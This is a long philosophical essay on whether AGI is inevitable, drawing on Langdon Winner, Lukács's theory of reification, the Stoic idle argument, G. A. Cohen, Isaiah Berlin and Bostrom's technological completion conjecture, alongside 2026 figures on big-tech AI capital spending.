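The companies also depend on one another. Microsoft rents computing capacity from smaller firms, and late last year it signed a contract with one of them, Nebius, worth almost $20 billion and running into the 2030s. In the third quarter Microsoft spent $45.2 billion instead of the $50 billion it had forecast. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports that Microsoft's suppliers had delivered some of the capacity late and that its plans had not changed.

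But the imperative is conditional. It covers what people must do if they want a result and have chosen a particular means, not whether they should want the result. A company with paying customers for its AI has to keep its data centres running, but it doesn't have to train a more powerful model next year. The imperative therefore explains well why AI companies need so much electricity, but only weakly why they should go on to AGI.

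In that gap, named people are making decisions. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that the company still expected its capital spending to rise considerably in 2027, and 聯合新聞網 puts the figure above $300 billion. Ashkenazi and the rest of Alphabet's leadership decide how much to spend, although the word "expect", which finance chiefs usually use, makes a budget sound like something outside their control. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the company to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026. Suppliers can delay that spending, as they did in the summer, but they didn't choose the plan.

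### Reverse adaptation

In reverse adaptation, people adjust what they want to match the tools they have, instead of choosing tools to suit what they want. First a general aim narrows to a specific one, as when the wish to move about becomes the wish for a car. People then have to support everything the car depends on. They judge the arrangement by what they can easily measure, such as speed or cost, and gradually neglect the rest. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Mars Hill Audio quotes in its introduction to Winner's book, described the result: "'Know-how' takes on an ultimate value."

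Winner's clearest example is the American college entrance examination of the 1970s. A computer marked it, so it could test only what students could show by filling in squares with a pencil, and students and teachers prepared for that. Nobody had decided that writing was unimportant, but writing skills seemed to be getting worse, and an official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that they wouldn't require writing if the test didn't.

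Large organisations can do this on purpose. Winner describes five ways:

- They control the markets that were supposed to discipline them.
- They influence the politicians and regulators who oversee them.
- They look for a new mission when they have completed the old one.
- They create the needs that they serve.
- They find a threat or a shortage that justifies their growth.

After NASA put men on the Moon, it needed new projects, and Winner thought its underlying argument for all of them was that the country shouldn't break up the team. Electricity companies in his day spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of power while warning the public about an energy crisis.

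Winner's wording obscures who is acting. He writes that "the system" seeks a mission or discovers a crisis, although he explains that he means people and machines together. NASA's managers wanted to keep the team, and aircraft manufacturers and their home cities wanted the contracts. Seymour Melman, who wanted critics to name the people in charge, would have objected to the wording itself.

Winner's defence is that anyone in their position would have to do much the same. His best evidence is Lenin. In 1918, with the Bolsheviks in power, Lenin called on the Soviet state to adopt whatever was valuable in the Taylor system, an American method of analysing workers' movements and eliminating the unnecessary ones, even though he thought it partly a refined form of capitalist brutality. He also postponed the goals of communism in favour of electrification and economic growth. If even a revolutionary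 ended up running factories by capitalist methods, Winner may be right that the requirements of large-scale industry outweigh the wishes of whoever owns it.

But Lenin was a Marxist, and Marx had admired modern industry and expected the revolution to speed up its development. Lenin may therefore have wanted much of this before he had any factories to run, in which case running them didn't change his aims. Winner also calls reverse adaptation a hypothesis. He suggests testing it by working out how much of the federal budget or consumer spending follows the pattern, but he doesn't do this himself.

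AI fits parts of this description. Laboratories measure progress largely by test scores, which favour work that a machine can mark, such as mathematics and programming. A company that set out to help people in their jobs could come to treat the scores as the aim, much as schools did with the entrance examination. But the original aim can survive the measurement. The mathematician who used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis was working on a problem people had cared about since 1859.

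It is less clear that the companies are manufacturing the demand for AI. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), a Fortune article, reports high demand as well as high spending, with revenue at Microsoft's Azure cloud business up 48 percent in a year. Winner thought that people who say they need something generally do, so he wouldn't call these paying customers' needs false, but he would ask whether they'd have needed the product if nobody had been selling it. Some of them may not have. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026), an Italian regional news report, partly credits the growth of Microsoft's online office software to Copilot, an AI assistant that the company added to programs many offices already used. But a similar question could be asked about almost any new product, including ones that people later considered essential.

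### The loss of agency

Unlike reverse adaptation, which changes people's goals, the loss of agency makes it hard to find out who intended an outcome. It begins with specialisation, which leaves everyone relying on what strangers know. Computers then hide many of the connections between people by handling transactions that clerks used to handle. When something goes wrong, everyone involved can truthfully say that they did only a small part.

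Winner takes his main examples from war. In 1966 analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses studied the American bombing of North Vietnam and found that it had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. The military counted destroyed bridges and roads accurately enough, but it assessed the bombing and the ground war separately, so the counts couldn't show whether the policy was working.

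William Calley, an American lieutenant tried for killing civilians at My Lai, argued in his defence that he was a minor figure in a vast mechanism. The commanders above him said that they hadn't known what was happening in the field. Winner, who calls complex organisations "vast webs of extenuating circumstances", points out that being close to the deed and being far from it both counted as excuses, which leaves nobody to blame.

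His most interesting case is Kaiser Wilhelm II on 1 August 1914. Germany had begun to mobilise for a war on two fronts when the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France out of it. He ordered his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke told him this was impossible, because the arrangements had taken a year to complete and nobody could alter them. A single army corps needed 140 trains, and another 140 for its supplies.

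Winner presents the Kaiser as unable to stop his own war plan. But the historian Barbara Tuchman, from whom he takes the story, cites evidence that the Germans could have halted it. This evidence deserves more weight than Winner gives it when he says briefly that it was no comfort to the Kaiser. Changing the railway timetables would have been difficult, but the Kaiser gave up that day because an expert assured him it couldn't be done.

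The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that this is no cause for worry, because nobody needs to understand the whole of a society if people change it in small steps and every important interest has some agency or group looking after it. Winner doubts that bargaining among these groups reliably produces good results. Lindblom also held that societies can survive certain kinds of change only if they happen slowly, so METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed makes his argument harder to apply to AI.

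AI adds a kind of incomprehension that Winner anticipated. He quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who argued that someone who writes an evolving program may not know what it will do, and so can't take full credit or responsibility for it. Winner asked what would stop such a program from doing harm. The Riemann proof, which no human yet fully understands, is a harmless example of the same difficulty. If AI systems come to write most of the code that trains their successors, it will become harder to say who is responsible for how the successors behave. For now, people still direct that work, as METR found at Anthropic.

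Some information is hidden from outsiders because people chose to withhold it, not because it is complex. Anthropic may have had a good reason for its redactions to METR's report, but it could have decided otherwise. A government could order a company to disclose its records, but it couldn't make the Riemann proof easy to understand.

### Momentum

Thomas Hughes, an American historian who studied the growth of electric power networks, used the term "technological momentum" for something close to these mechanisms. According to a summary on the blog Cyborgology, people become committed to existing systems psychologically as well as practically, and builders are at least as committed as users. The blog suggests that companies like Google keep promising to stay as flexible as start-ups because they find it so hard to do.

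Hughes also thought that society can shape a system fairly easily while it is young. As the system gathers staff, money, customers and habits, it becomes harder to redirect and influences society more in return. Winner explains how people lose control of a technology, and Hughes adds that they lose it gradually.

By some measures the AI build-out is still young. By Fitzgerald's count, the four big companies have spent over $2 trillion on capital projects in their history, and more than $515 billion of that, about a quarter, in the first nine months of 2026. Hood also says that about three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending now goes on equipment with a short working life, mainly chips, up from half the year before. A motorway commits a country for generations, but Microsoft will have to replace its chips much sooner, and each time its executives will have to choose whether to continue.

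Debt and contracts give more parties a reason to oppose a slowdown. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24, which also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. Lenders who have paid for data centres want them to earn money, and so do the suppliers waiting on Alphabet's orders.

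Investors can also act as a brake. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent in the first trading session after its results, LaC News24 reports. Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, expects spending to peak in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網. Her forecast may be wrong, but it suggests that Oracle doesn't regard its own growth as unstoppable.

Cyborgology concludes that drift, the imperative and momentum together produce an "irreversible" forward motion. People could abandon their technologies in theory, but the disruption would be more than they could bear. This argument mainly concerns fossil fuels and nuclear power, which heat homes and keep factories running. Data centres and present-day AI are beginning to become similarly hard to abandon as more businesses rely on them, but AGI is not, because nobody can depend on a system that doesn't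 exist yet.

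## Lukács and second nature

Many people talk about AGI as if it were a natural event. Winner's four mechanisms explain how people stop directing a technology better than they explain why the outcome looks like a law of nature, even to the executives who approve the budgets. Lukács worked on that question between 1914 and 1925, with novels, factories and law courts in mind. He took the core of his answer from Karl Marx.

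### Marx's commodity

A commodity is anything people produce in order to exchange it. In *Capital* (1867) Marx asked why a commodity's value looks like one of its natural properties, such as its weight. Suppose a weaver sells cloth and buys bread with the money. She and the baker are working for each other, but she deals with loaves and a price she can't influence, rather than with a fellow worker. A relation between two people's work therefore looks to her like a relation between two things. Marx called this the fetishism of commodities, because people who worship a fetish also believe that a human-made object has powers of its own.

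Marx didn't think the weaver was foolish, because as long as producers meet only through the market, she really does have to reckon with prices. But he thought people mistook social arrangements for economic laws only in some societies. A serf who worked part of the week on his lord's land knew who benefited from that work, so he was unlikely to make this mistake.

Marx's purest example is money lent at interest, in a passage that Lukács (1923) quotes at length in *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat*. The loan seems to grow by itself, as a pear tree bears pears, and this hides the borrower's workers, who produced the income that pays the interest. Someone who rejects Marx's theory that labour is the source of value can still accept this, since the interest has to come from something somebody did with the money.

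### A world that has gone dead

Lukács wrote *The Theory of the Novel* in 1914 and 1915, before he became a Marxist, and published it in a journal in 1916. He compares the world of the Homeric epics with that of the modern novel. In Homer's Greece, as he imagined it, the family and the state had as much meaning for people as their own inner lives, and nobody needed to ask what they were for. Modern people, he argues, inherit institutions whose original reasons they no longer feel. They have to learn the rules and comply, much as they learn the seasons.

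Lukács called these institutions a second nature. A harmless example is the academic gown. Medieval scholars wore gowns partly to keep warm, and students now hire them because graduation ceremonies require it. Lukács had graver cases in mind. He wrote of a "charnel-house of long-dead interiorities", meaning forms that remain after the purposes other people gave them have died.

The literary historian Franco Moretti, in *Lukács's Theory of the Novel*, compares this with the German Romantic poet Novalis, whom Lukács quotes on his first page. For Novalis, a world without meaning is one that the gods have left, whereas for Lukács the lost meaning came from people, in "structures made by man for man". People can presumably remake what people made, but Lukács offered no way of doing so in 1916. In his 1967 preface to a new edition of *History and Class Consciousness*, he recalled that any way out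 had then seemed a utopian mirage.

Lukács's picture of Greece is doubtful as history. By 1923 he had noted that even the noblest ancient thinkers couldn't regard the fate of slaves as a human fate, which is hard to reconcile with a society whose institutions made sense to everyone. In a 1962 preface to *The Theory of the Novel*, he also criticised the book's method of building large generalisations on a few characteristics that he had mostly grasped by intuition. The idea of second nature survives these criticisms, because institutions can outlast the reasons for them even if Greece was never as he described it.

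### Reification

Lukács joined the Hungarian Communist Party in 1918, served in the revolutionary government of 1919 and fled to Vienna when it fell. There he wrote the central essay of *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), on reification. Reification happens when relations between people come to look and work like relations between things. Such a relation acquires what Lukács called a "phantom objectivity". It seems so rational and complete that people no longer notice it is a relation between people.

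The general theory of reification belongs more to Lukács than to Marx. In *Capital*, the word "reification" occurs only in a set formula, according to *History and Class Consciousness as a Theory of the Novel*, an essay in the journal *Mediations*. Much of what Lukács added came from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that modern firms and states both run on calculation.

Lukács begins with the factory, where managers break the work into small operations and time each one. The worker no longer makes a whole product, and his personal qualities become sources of error. He has to fit into a system that is already running by its own rules. Lukács finds the same pattern outside the factory. Weber had compared the modern judge to a vending machine, with the files and the fee going in at the top and the judgment coming out at the bottom. Civil servants make it a point of honour to submit completely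 to procedure. Journalists, whom Lukács thought the most grotesque case, sell their own convictions and powers of expression as if these were goods.

Lukács calls the resulting attitude "contemplative", though a person who has it may be extremely busy. Such a person takes the laws of the process as given and acts only within them, calculating what will happen and protecting himself against accidents. An insurance company, one of Lukács's examples, works out the probable effects of such laws without trying to change them. Lukács thought that bosses had the same attitude, and that an entrepreneur facing a new kind of machinery, or a technologist asking whether a scientific advance will be profitable, differs from the worker at his machine only in degree. He quotes Marx's remark that the property-owning class lives in the same alienation as the workers but "feels at home" in it.

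This describes much of the AI industry. The head of a laboratory may control billions of dollars and still set his budget by predicting what his rivals will do, as a farmer plants by predicting the rain. It also fits the colleagues Alexandr Wang complained about, who assume that superintelligence is coming and ask only how to make it safe. In Lukács's terms, they are guarding against accidents in a process they have accepted. That isn't always a failing, though. Insurers do useful work, and a researcher who really can't stop AGI is right to make it safer.

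Lukács didn't think reading his critique would be enough to make people drop this attitude. He calls the appearance an illusion but "a necessary one", because each person does meet the market as something already finished. An individual can learn its laws and profit from them but can't change the process alone. The laws result from what everyone does, though no one intends them. Lukács even argues that nobody could fully know the law governing the whole, since anyone who did would have a monopoly and competition would end.

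Lukács thought that the parts of the economy seem to obey iron laws in ordinary times, but that in a crisis the connections between them suddenly break and turn out to have been a matter of luck. He is right that a crash refutes the belief that the old regularities were eternal, but it doesn't follow that anyone is then in charge. The people caught in a bank run, for example, don't control it.

Lukács expected the working class to overcome the view of society as a world of fixed things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg (György) Lukács*, recent interpreters stress that he did not think workers see society any more clearly than owners do, since both hold this view. Owners can reconcile it with their sense of themselves as active people, but workers, who sell themselves by the hour, find that they are things too. The contradiction pushes workers to look beyond this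 view, but insight alone wouldn't be enough, and they would have to change society together.

Other Marxists objected early, including Weinstein, whose critique appeared in English in 2015 and who may have read only the first of the essay's three parts. The main complaint, in a text published by Platypus, a Marxist discussion group, is that Marx had already shown why reification is necessary in a society of commodities, and that Lukács inflated this into a "monistic" theory of everything, including consciousness. This is a fair warning to anyone who applies the theory to AI, because if all of modern life is reified, calling talk of AGI reified tells us nothing special about AGI. The concept is useful only when we can identify the particular people and decisions that a supposed law conceals.

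### The quarrel with Bukharin

Lukács discusses technology most directly in his 1925 review of a popular textbook of Marxist sociology, published in 1921 by Nikolai Bukharin, one of the leaders of the Soviet Communist Party. The review later appeared in English as *Technology and Social Relations*. The editor of a Swedish translation, *Bucharins historiska materialism* (1981), remarks that a Hungarian exile could still attack a leading Soviet communist this sharply without suffering for it, and that this would have been unthinkable five years later.

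Bukharin held that a society's technique determines how its people work together, and that society depends "in the last analysis" on the development of technique. This is close to what Winner called the strong doctrine of technological determinism. Lukács replied that technique is an important part of a society's productive forces, but is neither the whole of them nor the ultimate cause of changes in them. He thought that looking for what drives history outside the relations between people leads to fetishism.

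Lukács first used one of Bukharin's own arguments against him. The German Marxist Heinrich Cunow had claimed that a country's raw materials determine which techniques it develops. Bukharin answered that ore is not a raw material until somebody knows how to smelt it, so the influence of nature itself depends on technique. Lukács agreed, but argued that technique also has to be explained, and that the explanation lies in how a society organises its production. Technique, unlike climate or soil, at least changes over time, but Lukács thought that treating it as the basic cause was only a more refined version of the same mistake.

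Lukács took his historical evidence from two transitions. Bukharin had said that new technique ended slavery because slaves ruin complicated machinery and so stop being profitable. Lukács reversed cause and effect. He argued that the Romans had so many slaves that they had no reason to organise work rationally, whereas a labour shortage gave medieval employers one. He thought this eventually led to modern techniques in milling, mining and firearms.

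The other transition is from the guild workshop to the capitalist factory. Lukács follows Marx, who observed that the first capitalist manufacturers used the same methods as the guilds and simply put more workers under one employer. This arrangement and a growing mass market created demands that hand tools couldn't meet, and machines followed. Lukács concludes that modern technique completed capitalism but did not originally cause it. He allows that machines then sped up the process and affected society in return.

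The factory example is the more convincing of the two. Nineteenth-century sugar planters in Cuba and Louisiana ran steam-powered mills with slave labour, which counts against Bukharin and also against Lukács's claim that slavery makes rational technique impossible. Lukács's claim is partly protected by his admission that little was known about slavery where it survived inside a world economy based on wages.

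AI developed in a sequence similar to the factory's. A few companies had grown rich on advertising, software and cloud computing before anyone knew that enormous models would be worth training. Without such companies, scientists might still have discovered the method, but only governments could have paid to use it on today's scale.

The review ends with an argument about prediction that applies even more closely to AGI. Bukharin thought that social science can predict as natural science does. He wrote that we don't yet know enough to say how fast social processes are moving, "but we know their direction". Many people who think AGI is inevitable take the same position, arguing about the year but treating its arrival as settled. Lukács answered that we can know only tendencies because of the nature of society, not because of our ignorance. Unlike a planet's orbit, a social tendency holds only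 as long as people don't act against it, and more data wouldn't change that.

Lukács quotes Lenin twice in support. Lenin had said that wars of national liberation might be very unlikely in an age of empires but that nobody could rule them out. He had also told fellow revolutionaries that there is no "absolutely hopeless situation", even for capitalism, and that only practice could prove otherwise. A Marxist blog reposted the review in 2012 as *Lukács on Bukharin's "Theory of Historical Materialism"*, with an introduction by Ben Brewster. He explains that, for Lukács, proving that capitalism must fall, or that it can't, distracts people from working out how to bring it down.

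Lukács's argument counts against the claim that AGI is strictly inevitable, but much less against the claim that it is highly probable. Birth rates usually fall as countries grow richer, and a demographer can predict this with some confidence even though every couple is free to do otherwise. The claim that AGI will very probably arrive is of this kind, and Lukács gives no reason to think it false. He also doesn't treat technical change as a matter of free choice. He traces the pressure for it to the relations between the people who own and work the machines, rather than to the machines themselves, and that pressure may be just as strong.

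### What Lukács took back

Lukács publicly retracted *History and Class Consciousness* in 1933, but he was living in Moscow under Stalin, so the retraction is poor evidence of what he believed. His 1967 preface to the book is better evidence. He wrote it after Stalin's death, and after the party had expelled him following the Hungarian uprising of 1956. In it he defended parts of the book as well as attacking it. Baehrens notes that Lukács also commented there on his earlier self-criticisms.

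Lukács's most important correction was to separate two ideas he had taken from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Objectification happens whenever people put a purpose into something outside themselves, as when a carpenter makes a chair. Alienation happens when, under certain social conditions, what people have made comes to dominate them. In 1923 Lukács had treated the two as the same, which in 1967 he called a "fundamental and crude error". It implied either that people could escape alienation only by abolishing objects altogether, or that alienation was simply part of being human, a view that suited philosophers who preferred not to criticise any particular society. Lucero-Montaño's *Lukács's 1967 Preface to History and Class Consciousness* quotes his revised view that objectification "cannot be eliminated from human life in society".

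Many complaints about AI are really about objectification. A model keeps working after its engineers have left the company and does things they didn't plan, but something similar is true of a bridge or a constitution. To show that people are alienated from AI, a critic has to show who is subject to it and through what arrangement, such as an employer's use of it to set the pace of work.

Lukács also withdrew some of what he had said about contemplation. In 1923 he had described industry as merely the object of society's laws. In 1967 he called this a half-truth at best, which applied only to the capitalist economy as a whole, because every act of production is done for a purpose. The finance chiefs who approve data centres also act for a purpose, even though nobody intends the industry's total spending.

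Finally, Lukács conceded that even accurate self-knowledge can't end alienation. He now thought his idea that the working class would become both the author and the subject of history had been an attempt to "out-Hegel Hegel". He had been right in 1923 that people can change their social arrangements only by acting together, but wrong to suppose that he knew which people would do it.

### Second nature in concrete and steel

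The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *The "New" Lukács*, blames the English translation for part of the confusion about reification. Lukács wrote of "forms of objectivity", the different ways something can be an object, but the translator put "objective forms". Readers then took reification to be a set of false ideas. Feenberg thinks reification also shapes physical things. A capitalist society organises its workplaces, offices and machines so that people in them become as measurable and predictable as the objects of physics.

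If he is right, second nature is partly physical. An assembly-line worker could read Lukács and fully understand that managers chose the speed of the belt, but she would still have to keep up with it.

Feenberg is hopeful because the lives that technical systems organise never quite fit those systems, so people resist, and their resistance can change the design. He thinks no modern society can do without some kind of rational organisation, so the aim is to make systems serve human needs better. His article mentions movements in medicine, city planning, communications and the environment that have tried to do this, but it doesn't work through a case. All of these movements concern changing a technology that people already use. They suggest that the public could influence what AI systems are like, but they are weaker evidence that it could decide against building AGI.

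Scholars disagree about how far such resistance could go. Theodor Adorno and others read Lukács as promising a society without reification, which they found implausible. Feenberg and others reply that Lukács described a struggle that never ends. The second reading is easier to believe, and it implies that people might win control over one technology and lose it over the next.

### Winner's machines and Marx's worker

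Winner comes close to Lukács in a part of *Autonomous Technology* called "Autonomy and Animism", where he asks how lifeless things could seem alive. He answers that people have transferred their own life into them, an idea he finds in Marx's early writings on alienated labour. In those writings, the worker puts his life into the object he makes, which then belongs to somebody else and confronts him as an alien power. Winner uses the same idea in his reading of E. M. Forster's Machine.

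Winner and Lukács had both read Marx, which is enough to explain the likeness, so it doesn't show that Winner took anything from Lukács. Marx thought the worker's product comes to dominate him because a capitalist owns it, so a change of ownership could end this. Lukács thought capitalists were subject to the same condition, though he still blamed capitalism for it. Winner doubts that changing the owner is enough, and cites Lenin's enthusiasm for American factory methods as evidence. Winner is therefore more useful for understanding a state-run AI programme, where there may be no private owner to blame. For a race between companies, Lukács is more useful because he explains how rivals can together produce a pressure that none of them wants.

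### Whether it helps to know that a compulsion is social

The main objection to this argument is that it makes no practical difference, because second nature still constrains people who recognize it as a social product. Even if nothing in nature forces anyone to build AGI and the pressure comes entirely from markets and rival armies, a company that understands this will still lose customers if it stops, and a government that understands it may still fear its enemies.

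Lukács would accept most of this, since he said that an individual can't change the process. The history of duelling supports him, but it also shows the collective change that his claim leaves room for. Before Alexander Hamilton, the first American treasury secretary, met Aaron Burr in 1804, he wrote that he opposed duelling on religious and moral grounds. He went anyway because he thought refusing would destroy his usefulness in public life, and Burr killed him. Understanding the custom did not free him from it. But in Britain and the United States, duelling had almost disappeared by the end of the century, after laws, army regulations and public opinion had turned against it, and men could decline a challenge without disgrace.

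The objection refutes the view that exposing a compulsion is enough to end it. But the distinction between social and natural compulsion still matters, because the two call for different responses. People can only adapt to a law of physics, whereas they can change a custom or a market if enough of them act together. With AI, it is hard to know how many would be enough and whether they could trust one another, because the companies and states competing to build AGI don't share a government, as duellists in one country did.

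### Limits that nobody made

A different objection is that some facts about AI aren't social. Chips give off heat, and signals can't travel faster than light. Developers have to find out by experiment how much a model improves with ten times the computing power, and no law or treaty could change the answer. Lukács was badly placed to deal with this objection in his 1923 book, because he argued there that nature is itself a social category. In 1967 he admitted that the book had lost sight of nature's independent existence, and that this had damaged his account of economics.

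Moore's law shows how the two kinds of fact get mixed up. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later revised to every two years. The trend lasted for decades and came to look like a law of nature. It depended partly on physics, which allowed components to keep shrinking, and partly on chip companies, which planned their research around the trend and spent heavily to keep up with it. If they had stopped spending, the doubling would have ended, even though the physics would have been the same.

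Natural facts therefore give little support to the claim that AGI is inevitable. Some could rule it out or delay it for a very long time. If Ramez Naam is right that each gain takes more resources than the last, progress may slow whatever people want. Even if the returns are good, developers could still choose not to invest.

But nature affects how hard AGI development would be to stop. A government could switch off large data centres but could do little about a method that worked on an ordinary laptop.

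## What "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls AGI inevitable may be making any of five claims.

- Fatalism: AGI will happen whatever anyone does.
- Conditional inevitability: AGI will happen if people keep working on it.
- Individual powerlessness: no single person, company or country can prevent it.
- Collective powerlessness: no group of them could prevent it, even by acting together.
- Imminence: AGI will happen soon, and in roughly the form that the laboratories are now pursuing.

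Fatalism is the strongest of these claims. If AGI will come whatever anyone does, it will also come if people keep working on it, and nobody can prevent it, alone or with others. So a fatalist has to accept conditional inevitability and both kinds of powerlessness. A fatalist doesn't have to accept imminence, because AGI could be certain to come and still be three hundred years away.

The other claims imply much less. Conditional inevitability is compatible with many people having the power to stop AGI. A kettle on a lit stove will boil if everybody leaves it alone, but anyone in the kitchen can turn off the gas. Individual powerlessness doesn't imply collective powerlessness. One driver who stays at home won't clear a traffic jam, but half the drivers could. The reverse implication does hold, since what people can't do together, none of them can do alone.

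Collective powerlessness is different from fatalism, because an event that no one can prevent may still not happen. No group of people can prevent an earthquake in Lisbon next year, but there probably won't be one. Similarly, AGI might never arrive because it is too hard to build, even if no one has the power to prevent it.

Whether AGI is imminent is a separate question from whether anyone has the power to stop it. Similarly, a theatre can cancel a play the day before it opens.

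People often argue for one of these claims and then draw a conclusion that requires another. Good evidence that AGI will arrive by 2030 if the laboratories carry on would support conditional inevitability and imminence, but it would not be evidence that a law couldn't stop them.

### Despite what people do, or because of it

The Stoics believed that fate settles everything. More than two thousand years ago, their opponents challenged them with what became known as the idle or lazy argument, which Cicero recorded in a passage of *On Fate* that Lexitechnia's *The Lazy Argument* reproduces. According to the argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call a doctor. One or the other is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Bailly's *CLAS 196/PHIL 196*, a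 set of university notes on Stoicism, points out that the same reasoning would make every human effort superfluous.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied that some events are "co-fated". You may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because you called. In that case it is false that you would have recovered without calling. In another of Cicero's examples, Laius may be fated to have a son, Oedipus, but it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman.

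The Stoic scholar Keith Seddon, quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, objects that if fate settles everything, it also settled that you would call the doctor, so it is hard to see how you chose freely. Chrysippus's answer was that people respond to events according to their own characters, just as a cylinder and a cone roll differently after the same push because of their shapes. Not everyone finds this satisfying, but Chrysippus did refute the idle argument's conclusion that effort is useless, whether or not he could explain free will.

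The idle argument is no better when applied to AGI. On this argument, if AGI is coming, it will come whether or not governments pass a law against it, and if it isn't coming, they don't need a law. But if AGI comes, it will be because people trained the models, and a law might change what those people do. The same argument would also make the laboratories' work pointless, since AGI would arrive or fail to arrive whatever they did.

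Marxists had the same difficulty with revolution. The *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, as Stillman quotes it, declared the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the working class "equally inevitable". The British Marxist John Molyneux asks why anyone needs to fight for socialism if it is inevitable.

G. A. Cohen, a Canadian philosopher who taught at Oxford, answered it in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He wrote that for Marx the revolution is inevitable "not despite what men may do, but because of" what rational people can be expected to do. In this sentence Cohen was rejecting fatalism in the sense defined above. On his reading, there would be no revolution if workers did nothing, but Marx expected them to act. Left Voice, a socialist site that quotes the sentence, nonetheless calls Cohen's view of history fatalist.

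But it is hard to know what rational people are bound to do. More than 170 years after the *Manifesto*, workers in the richest capitalist countries haven't made the revolution it predicted. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) defends Cohen by comparing his claim with the supply and demand curves in economics textbooks, which are useful even though not everyone is equally rational. The comparison works for the price of bread, because the mistakes of millions of shoppers tend to cancel out, but it works less well for AGI, where a few dozen executives and politicians make most of the important decisions and one stubborn person can make a big difference.

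Given Cohen's distinction, the claim that AGI is inevitable can sensibly mean that laboratories, investors and governments have such strong reasons to build AGI that they will. It can't sensibly mean that AGI will arrive despite everyone's efforts to stop it, since nobody would then be building it. The first may well be true, but it is a prediction about choices, and it could change if the reasons did. For example, if a government made it a crime to train models above a certain size, a company that had every reason to build AGI would then have a strong reason to stop.

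If recursive self-improvement begins, further progress may no longer depend on what researchers choose to do, and superintelligence could arrive despite what people do. But people would still have had to build the systems that began the process, and they might still be able to cut off the electricity.

The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin worried that people would use inevitability as an excuse. He published his lecture "History as an Alibi" in 1954 as *Historical Inevitability*, according to a Wolfson College bibliography. In it he attacked the belief that "vast, impersonal forces" govern history, which he thought a growing number of historians held, according to *John Plamenatz on ‘Historical Inevitability’*. In a passage quoted in The Spectator's 1955 review, he said that all genuine determinism entails "the elimination of the notion of human responsibility". According to Maar's *A Critical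 Commentary on Isaiah Berlin’s Philosophy of History*, Berlin thought historians couldn't avoid making moral judgements, so if determinism were true, historians would have to rewrite much of what they say.

Berlin's critics complained that he had condemned too many people at once. Isaac Deutscher, Trotsky's biographer, said Berlin had built an intellectual guillotine and led a queue of philosophers and theologians up to it, according to Socialist Studies' *Historical Inevitability*, a Marxist article that takes Deutscher's side. The complaint is fair. Berlin treated the belief that every event has causes as nearly the same as the belief that nobody can help what happens, but a surgeon's decision to operate has causes and still saves the patient.

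Berlin's original title is more useful here than his general argument. If AGI comes because of what people do, an executive building it can't use its inevitability as an alibi, because he is one of the causes.

### If efforts continue

The most careful statement of conditional inevitability is the Technological Completion Conjecture in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

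Bostrom expects this because neglecting a capability only delays it. Researchers may reach it indirectly, or better instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort. Reading the first human genome took an international project more than a decade, whereas a single laboratory can now read one in days. Anyone who had blocked the original project would have found it much harder to keep blocking sequencing as the equipment got cheaper.

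The condition covers science and technology in general, not just AI research. So if Bostrom is right, closing every AI laboratory wouldn't be enough to prevent AGI for good. Chip designers, mathematicians and neuroscientists would carry on, and in time their work would make AGI easy to build. This is a much stronger claim than saying AGI will arrive if AI companies keep working on it.

But it is only a conjecture, and Bostrom says it could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that nobody ever reaches it, even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even though science as a whole continues. Supporters of a ban on AGI hope for the second possibility. Bostrom doesn't show that it can't happen, and he allows that someone could find the general idea plausible and still look for exceptions.

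The conjecture also doesn't include a date. Bostrom thinks the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. In his example, you may have no idea where a traveller will be one hour into her journey but know that she will have arrived after five. This is a good reason to separate "eventually" from "soon". But the prediction depends on the traveller wanting to get there, and she could turn back.

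The conjecture also leaves open what form a technology will take and whether people will use it. Bostrom writes about capabilities, which several technologies might provide. He thinks that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all. He also says that people can have a capability without using it. The difference between having and using a capability is clearer for a bomb than for AGI, because the only sure way to find out whether a system is an AGI is to put it to work.

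### Inventions with several inventors

Historical evidence for inevitability comes mostly from inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) collected 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, and doesn't depend on any one inventor. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. "Given the railroad and electric motors," Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

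Later research has mostly strengthened their case. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), the writer Brian Potter examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and concluded that "multiple invention was extremely common", as the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. He adds that the exceptions were often accidents.

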